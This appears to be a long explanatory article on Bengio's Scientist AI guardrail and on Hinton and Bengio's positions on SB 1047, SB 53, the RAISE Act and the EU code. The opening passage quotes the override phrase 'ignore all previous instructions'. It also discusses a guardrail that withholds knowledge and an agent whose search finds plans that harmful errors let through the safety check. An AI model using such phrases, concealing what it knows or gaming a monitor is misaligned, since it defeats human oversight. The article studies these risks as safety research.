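Deliberate misuse is another gap in the safety argument. In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that its answer would lead to harm, so the system refuses. But the guardrail is separate code, and Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it. The Predictor could then give a poisoner unusually reliable advice, so LawZero would have to guard its finished system at least as closely as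 companies guard theirs.

The design may offer some protection against tricks such as typing "ignore all previous instructions", which sometimes gets around a chatbot's rules. Scientist AI is not trained to follow orders and would record only that somebody wrote those words. An attacker might have more success targeting the software that sorts claims from facts, a problem the authors leave to future research.

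A last gap is that the network may not report everything it has learned. Researchers call the problem of getting it to do so eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that his system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. However, a guardrail that fails to report a danger could do as much harm as one that lies about it. Bengio and his colleagues try to draw out the unreported knowledge by making the Explainer put its reasons into words, but they accept that those words could leave out some of the information in the network.

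### Could goals emerge anyway?

Well before the 2026 theorem, critics questioned whether a system could remain free of goals. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* liked the direction of the research but did not think it gave any assurance of safety. The reader argued that the differences between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning would not hold in very capable systems. Such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and something equivalent to lasting goals could then arise wherever its picture of the world did not match reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* similarly predicts that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent.

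Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the more an AI's training depends on outcomes, the more likely it is to become a dangerous agent. This is the best argument for Bengio's approach, and it does not depend on the theorem. It supports the modest conclusion that Scientist AI would probably be less dangerous than an equally capable agent.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that it does not matter how a goal arises inside the network, because pursuing it would require a long series of wrong answers about harm, and such a pattern should be rare. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about what a goal is, but the argument still depends on whether one error can produce many others. It could in the critics' scenario, where a system draws many conclusions from one mistaken idea about itself.

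### Turning a Predictor into an agent

Customers want AI that does things, and a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can list possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and repeat. Critics have often treated this as a weakness of goal-free AI, but Bengio now plans to build such an agent himself. He told Wiblin that he had overemphasized the non-agentic side of Scientist AI when presenting it. The next stage after the guardrail is an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio said that a modified form of the training would give the same kind of guarantee.

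He may be right, but the 2026 theorem does not cover such an agent, and searching for good actions creates a new problem. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that considered 100,000 harmful plans would find about ten that passed, and if harmful shortcuts also tended to work well, it would often choose one of them. The theorem limits how often training produces a bad Predictor, but this agent's search would tend to find the errors even in a good one.

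The definition of harm would come under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues write that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their argument does not need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the training of the Predictor. That reassurance is much weaker once an agent is searching for plans that satisfy the guardrail.

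### Can LawZero keep up?

Even if Scientist AI is safe, it could arrive too late. Bengio told Wiblin that it could reuse most of the methods and data behind today's models, but that training a frontier version from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and even C$300 million is a small part of that. Starting from an existing language model would be much cheaper, but the theory rules this out for the real Predictor because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues would start from an existing model only in experiments, to test whether their training makes it more honest and better at reasoning.

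A guardrail can be less capable than the agent it supervises, because spotting a bad plan is often easier than inventing a good one. Building a guardrail is probably LawZero's best chance of being useful soon. But a weak Predictor may not understand what a much stronger agent's plan would do, and a cautious one might block so much that companies switch it off. In the July press release, LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. Two months later, Lu and Bengio described it more modestly as one layer of protection alongside tight permissions, independent checks and human approval.

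Wiblin asked why the leading companies had not invested in the idea if Bengio believes it could make AI more capable as well as more honest. Bengio answered that they were too busy competing with each other to try a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. On whether it would come in time, he said that with so much at stake it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show how likely the research is to succeed.

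Companies can now judge the published mathematics for themselves, but *Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments, so they have no measured results to compare with their own models. The paper proposes several tests. One is to ask about the same claim in both forms, "someone said x" and "x is true", and see whether the system distinguishes between them. Others would check whether its answers stay consistent when researchers paraphrase or translate a question. A third kind would compare networks with similar loss to see whether anything visible during training predicts which of them are dangerous. If something did, training might be favouring the dangerous ones, and C could be large.

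## What did they say about California's SB 1047?

Hinton and Bengio both supported Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its sponsors included Encode, then called Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

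### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. In June 2024 a researcher at the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

The table compares two developers, at an invented price of one dollar for 10¹⁸ operations.

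| | Just above the threshold | Just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 0.95 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost of computing | $105 million | $95 million |
| Covered model? | Yes | No |
| Duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, tests, yearly audit, incident reports | None |
| Maximum civil penalty for a harmful violation | $10.5 million the first time, $31.5 million after that | None |

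The two models might be equally dangerous. Whether the bill covers a model also depends on computing prices. If they halved, the first developer's $105 million training run would cost $52.5 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. From 2027 a state agency could change the threshold for the number of computing operations, but the $100 million minimum would rise with inflation and could not fall.

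The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill.

The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last case came closest to Hinton's and Bengio's fear of losing control of AI. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harms from information that an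 ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms from modified versions of the model, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the plan but could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. The state attorney general could ask for the full version.

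Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. It would not be allowed to release a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a phrase the bill left undefined. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

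The bill required developers to take reasonable care, the usual test in American negligence law, so a developer was not automatically liable if its model contributed to a disaster. Courts would consider how good the safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. The attorney general could seek the penalties in the table only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could also ask for damages or a court order.

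The whistleblower rules were broader. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the state that it was breaking the bill's rules, or punish them for doing so. Employees had the same protection if they reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law.

### How the bill changed in August

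Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August, giving Anthropic part of what it had asked for in July. Anthropic had wanted a law that held companies responsible for catastrophes instead of one the state could enforce before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the main changes. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and it removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates. It also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for violations that caused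 neither harm nor imminent risk. One amendment made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, which the earlier version had only required them to send to the regulator.

Some supporters were dismayed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a summary in which the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe (Marcus, *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*). The summary overstates the change, because the final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat and court orders to stop a violation. But a careless company that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat would probably have escaped a fine.

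### "The bare minimum"

On 7 August, a week before the amendments, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and "remarkably light-touch". They pointed out that it did not require a licence or government permission to train or release a model, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not make developers liable for catastrophes that were not their fault. Bengio had asked for licensing a year earlier, but he now gave its absence as a reason to support the bill.

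The four professors also warned that removing the bill's "basic measures" would be a historic mistake. Wiener then weakened several provisions, and Hinton and Bengio still supported the bill. They may not have regarded those provisions as basic, but their decision to accept less than what they had called the bare minimum needs some explanation.

In the letter, the professors answered two main objections. One came from investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied that the dangers were probable enough to justify testing and might emerge within years, and that if the risks were fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument holds for liability, which costs little if the disaster never happens, but a company has to pay for audits and lawyers either way.

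The other objection was that the bill would drive start-ups out of California. The professors answered that it covered only models costing over $100 million, and that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office. They thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. This is a good answer to the worry about relocation, though a company could still stay and do less research.

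They also compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which they said companies and governments had made safe through deliberate effort. When regulators let Boeing largely regulate itself, they wrote, the results had been "horrific". They described the bill as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, and said that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. The sandwich shop comparison is a fair point about how little AI law existed, but it doesn't show what the law should require. Researchers had no equivalent of a kitchen inspection, because they hadn't agreed on how to tell whether a new model was safe.

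Hinton also gave his own statement, which Wiener's office included in its releases. He said that forty years earlier nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the bill "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks, and wanted "legislation with real teeth" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). In September he endorsed a statement supporting the bill by around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios first reported the statement in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

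SB 1047 was detailed, but most of the detail concerned what developers had to write down, test and disclose. The bill left the choice of safety methods to them, so Hinton's support for it was consistent with his statement that scientists had not yet worked out how to make AI safe.

### Bengio's reply to Fei-Fei Li

The best-known academic opponent was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In a Fortune article on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…* (2024), Li argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, damage open-source software and cripple academic research, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. Bengio replied in Fortune nine days later.

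Bengio (2024) called the bill a "light touch and measured first step" in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He argued that its requirements resembled promises that leading companies had already made to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul, and that making them law would stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. He agreed with Li that federal rules would be better, but thought state action was essential while Congress was gridlocked.

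The article is less convincing on self-assessment. Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, then wrote in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The yearly audit partly reconciles the two statements, but the auditor would check the company's compliance with the bill, and the company would still run the main safety tests itself.

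TIME reported that Li's start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's article. Neither connection makes the arguments wrong, and several of the arguments can be checked against the bill.

### Disputes about what the bill said

Li's most alarming claim was that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", which would "devastate" the open-source community. Anyone can download and change an open model's weights, and developers feared that the programs they built on might suddenly stop working. Bengio replied, correctly, that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. Wiener had pointed to this exemption in a July interview, before Li's article appeared. But the misunderstanding lasted, and in an interview for Stanford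 Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley still worried that open-source developers could not ensure that an off switch worked.

Li also overstated the danger to small developers. She wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models, but hardly any of them could spend $100 million on training one, and the bill would not have required those who could to predict every use. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus answered that the bill dealt only with specific, serious harms and asked for reasonable safeguards against them. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but she worried that they might cross it if governments invested much more in university research.

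She was right that the bill did not deal with bias or deepfakes, but its supporters could reply that other bills did. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2024) argued that good laws against present misuse did not remove the need to prevent future harms. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before his veto.

Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, complained that developers found the requirements ambiguous and would need "armies of lawyers", while Bengio praised the bill for not being prescriptive. Both were describing its use of broad phrases such as "reasonable care". These let safety methods improve without a new law, but a company could not be certain it had done enough until a court decided. The amendments reduced this uncertainty by listing what courts should consider, and the state would have issued guidance from 2027.

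### Disputes about the future

No one could tell from the bill's wording whether it would reduce the supply of open models. Start-ups and universities depend on models that large companies release, so fewer releases could hurt them even if the bill placed no duties on them. Meta, which publishes its Llama models, made this one of its main objections. Ng also argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that academics need open models to find flaws and propose solutions, so fewer releases would make AI less safe.

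Bengio replied that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could withdraw the model. He admitted that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

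This was a real drawback of the bill, and an intended one. A developer can fix a model on its own servers after release, but it has to make an open model safe before release, even if users remove the safeguards. Under the bill, developers might have kept some very capable models private. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous such models become, and the two sides disagreed most about that.

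Ng's main argument was that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot control how it is used. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from trade groups and their allies, similarly says the bill's fundamental problem is that "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

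Ng is right about most uses. A hospital knows far more than a model's developer about how a diagnostic tool might hurt its patients. But his argument is weaker for the harms in the bill. Someone planning a biological attack will not obey a rule about uses, and a model might teach them how to build the weapon, which a motor cannot do. The developer may be the only one able to find the dangerous ability and block it before release. If an AI acts against everyone's wishes, there may be no user to hold responsible. Ng's position is therefore reasonable only if models are unlikely to have such abilities soon.

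The day after Hinton endorsed the employees' statement, Yann LeCun wrote that many supporters of the bill had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", according to VentureBeat. This might explain the views of some young employees, but not Hinton's, since he had left Google and had worked on neural networks for longer than LeCun.

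Later events, such as the companies' extra safeguards against biological weapons and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, support Hinton and Bengio's view of what AI can do. Neither involved a critical harm as the bill defined it. These events are good evidence that the dangerous abilities were close, but they don't show that SB 1047 would have prevented a catastrophe.

The companies were divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Anthropic decided after the amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors also preferred a federal law in principle but did not expect Congress to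 pass one.

Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several prominent Democrats also opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Eight California members of the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto it if it passed.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

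Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be justified. On these points he was closer to Hinton and Bengio than to many of the bill's opponents.

He objected mainly to the thresholds. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a weakness because the state could have lowered the threshold for computing operations but not the $100 million minimum, so the bill would have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Yet covering cheaper models would have placed duties on the start-ups and universities that Li wanted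 to protect.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk environment. Those criteria suit AI in hospitals or banks better than the harms in SB 1047, because someone can ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon. Finally, he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that Newsom thought it went both too far and not far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). He wished Newsom's office had raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

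Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. The group's recommendations led to SB 53, a narrower law that California passed in 2025.

Wiener's release on the veto repeated Hinton's earlier statement in favour of the bill. The sponsors' release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), offered Bengio for interviews but did not quote him. Neither release contains a reaction to the veto from either man. By May 2025, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues had signed a letter supporting another California bill, SB 813, which they called "the most responsive, well-designed model yet" because it could adapt as the technology changed. Newsom had similarly written in his veto message that any effective framework had to keep pace with AI.

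## Which laws did they back after SB 1047 was vetoed?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hinton and Bengio both backed California's SB 813, which would have set up a voluntary scheme, and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in a much weaker form than the one they had supported. Bengio also helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is more demanding of companies than either American bill. Neither man has a well-documented position on California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315, and their support for SB 1047 does not show that they backed either.

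### A voluntary scheme for California

In their letter of 17 April 2025 supporting SB 813, Hinton and colleagues argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary government agencies to regulate it well. Under the bill, the state attorney general would accredit private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, made up of independent experts, civil society leaders and people from industry. These bodies would write and publish safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers that chose to join would get "certain legal protections under state law".

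The 21 signatories included Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, who had also signed the 2024 letter on SB 1047, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed a similar system years earlier. They wrote that they might disagree about which other policies were needed.

SB 813 suited Hinton's view that scientists don't yet know how to make AI safe, because specialists could revise a standard much faster than a legislature could amend a law. But it was a surprising bill for someone who had asked for "legislation with real teeth". A careless company could stay out. The private bodies might also compete for members by setting easy standards, and the main safeguard would be the attorney general's power over their accreditation. The bill's legal protections would also weaken liability, which the two men had treated in 2024 as a fair way to hold companies to account. SB 813 did not become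 law that year.

### SB 53, which the industry could accept

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the law's requirements "commonsense guardrails". The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that these developers must write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their frontier models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

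SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with its protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the yearly audit, and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It is stricter in one respect, because California can fine a company for breaking its own published plan even if no harm or imminent threat results.

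Meta had opposed SB 1047, but it called SB 53 "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. More than 20 advocacy groups for technology and youth safety also supported the bill. Meta's approval suggests that it expected compliance to cost little, but doesn't prove that the law is weak, since large companies were already publishing safety frameworks and may have wanted their rivals to do the same.

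### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the bill's inspiration. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, and Fortune's *AI politics breaks into a New York congressional race* both name Hinton and Bengio as supporters, but neither quotes them.

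The bill they supported would have made developers publish their safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft had also required annual independent audits. In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), a group of associations objected to the audits as part of a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" that would place unworkable burdens on developers. Another opponent, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, made the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress.

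Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after negotiating amendments with its sponsors that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists some advantages over SB 53 that the sponsors kept: developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, they have to describe their safety plans in more detail, and they pay for a new state office that can issue regulations.

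Hinton and Bengio's known support dates from before these amendments, so it does not show that they approved of the weaker text. There is also no sign that they withdrew their support.

Bengio also influenced the debate indirectly, through the International AI Safety Report. The Senate's release on the signing quotes the report's list of possible dangers, including "society losing control over general-purpose AI", as a warning. It leaves out that the report's experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

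### Bengio and the European code

On 30 September 2024, the day after the veto in California, the European Commission appointed Bengio to help draft its code of practice. The EU's AI Act, which became law that year, sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through society. It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act describes duties such as assessing and reducing systemic risks in general terms, and the code sets out one way to meet them. In a joint statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs call it "a voluntary tool". A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

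Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical measures for reducing risk, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald's group covered how to identify and assess risks, and Marietje Schaake's covered how companies manage them internally. The three groups' work became a single chapter on safety and security, so readers can't tell which sentences are Bengio's. The chairs were independent experts, but companies, campaigners and governments commented on every draft, and the final text needed the Commission's approval.

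#### What the safety chapter requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments, which work roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a safety framework, which includes measurable levels of risk and a statement of which levels it will accept.
2. For each model, it looks for systemic risks. It always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control.
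3. It tests the model and estimates each risk, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release, and afterwards reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

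The fourth step is the most important difference from the American laws. A signatory to the code has to decide in advance what would make it hold a model back, and then keep to that decision, whereas a developer in California can publish a plan that never commits it to holding a model back. The signatory still chooses what level of risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge its choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

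#### How the drafts changed

The chairs published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. In the first, from November 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. Their *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) instead listed it among the risks for companies to consider. Under the final text, companies must still look for risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always assess. This change is open to the same complaint as Bengio's narrowing of the International AI Safety Report in 2026.

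The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final text has ten, mostly because the chairs merged some of them. Whistleblower protection, for example, was a separate commitment in the third draft and is part of a measure on a healthy "risk culture" in the final text.

Some changes did weaken the code. The third draft set a minimum standard for protecting a model's weights from theft, based on a security level defined by the RAND Corporation. In the final text, companies define their own security goal, though it must cover outside criminals and disloyal staff. The third draft also called for outside experts to assess a model's systemic risks, whereas the final text calls for outside tests of the model. A company can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

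The condition on release stayed in place throughout. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push developers towards measurably safer practices.

### What they asked for and what became law

SB 1047 is the best measure of what the two men wanted in 2024, because they called it the bare minimum. The table compares it with the two state laws as signed and with the safety and security chapter of the European code.

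| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Mainly the same large developers as SB 53 | Companies that sign and offer models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Reasonable care; safety plan; ability to shut down; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on new models; report incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish and follow a more detailed plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Set risk limits in advance; test; release only if risks are acceptable; report to the AI Office |
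| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None required; the plan has to explain any use of outside evaluators | None required; the plan has to explain any use of outside evaluators | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
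| In force | Never (vetoed 29 September 2024) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Act's duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have been fined $50 million for its first violation of SB 1047. The maximum fine would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, for one violation of SB 53 or a first violation of the RAISE Act, and $600 million under the AI Act. Fines in California could add up over several violations, and a public finding that the company broke its own safety plan might hurt it more than the fine. But $1 million alone would hardly affect a decision about when to release a model.

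### Canada's lapsed act

Bengio had less success in his own country. The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. In February 2024 Bengio urged a House of Commons committee to get the law passed quickly. He wanted a requirement to register the most powerful systems to take effect at once, without waiting for the detailed regulations.

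The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament before an election. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in May, promised to put less emphasis on regulation. Hinton had no comparable role in the debate, and his view of the bill is unclear.

### Audits in Illinois and preemption in Washington

Illinois revived SB 1047's outside audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires independent third parties to audit large developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), starting in 2028. The audit requirement is the part of SB 1047 that best fits Bengio's remark that companies should not "grade their own homework", but neither he nor Hinton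 is known to have campaigned for SB 315.

Congress could preempt all three state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Republicans in Congress first tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

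The 2026 proposals to override state laws offered some federal regulation in exchange. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

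Neither man has a well-documented position on preemption. In 2024 they said they would prefer federal rules, but that is different from wanting state rules removed first. Hinton complained to CBS in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any. He raised the lack of regulation again that November, in a discussion with Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). These remarks suggest that he would have disliked the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return. They are much weaker evidence of his view of the Senate bill, because a federal power to block a model would go further than anything in SB 1047.

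### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest federal proposal of 2026 on 3 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, which is close to the licensing that Bengio asked for in 2023. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

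On 16 September, a week before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill's text, Hinton was on the programme for Sanders's private briefing for senators of both parties, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). His place on the programme does not show that he supports the bill. The supporters whom Cappelletti quotes are employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also cited both Hinton and Bengio at the start of another bill, which would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law, but this is not evidence of what either man thinks of data centres.

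Both men had signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Sanders bill has no such condition, so someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose a permanent ban.

### Did they settle for disclosure?

Critics on the safety side can argue that Hinton and Bengio asked for little and that the resulting laws delivered even less. Bengio wanted licensing in 2023, but in 2024 both men praised SB 1047 partly because it required no licence, and in 2025 they backed a voluntary scheme. The laws that American states then passed mostly require companies to describe their own safety practices and follow them.

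The charge is fair about SB 813. It is weaker about the RAISE Act, since they had supported a version that would have kept dangerous models off the market, and Hochul and the sponsors agreed to remove that rule. It doesn't apply to the European code, where Bengio spent nine months on a text that sets out when companies should hold a model back. He seems to have adjusted what he accepted to what each legislature might pass. The EU already had a binding law to build on, while California's governor had just vetoed one.

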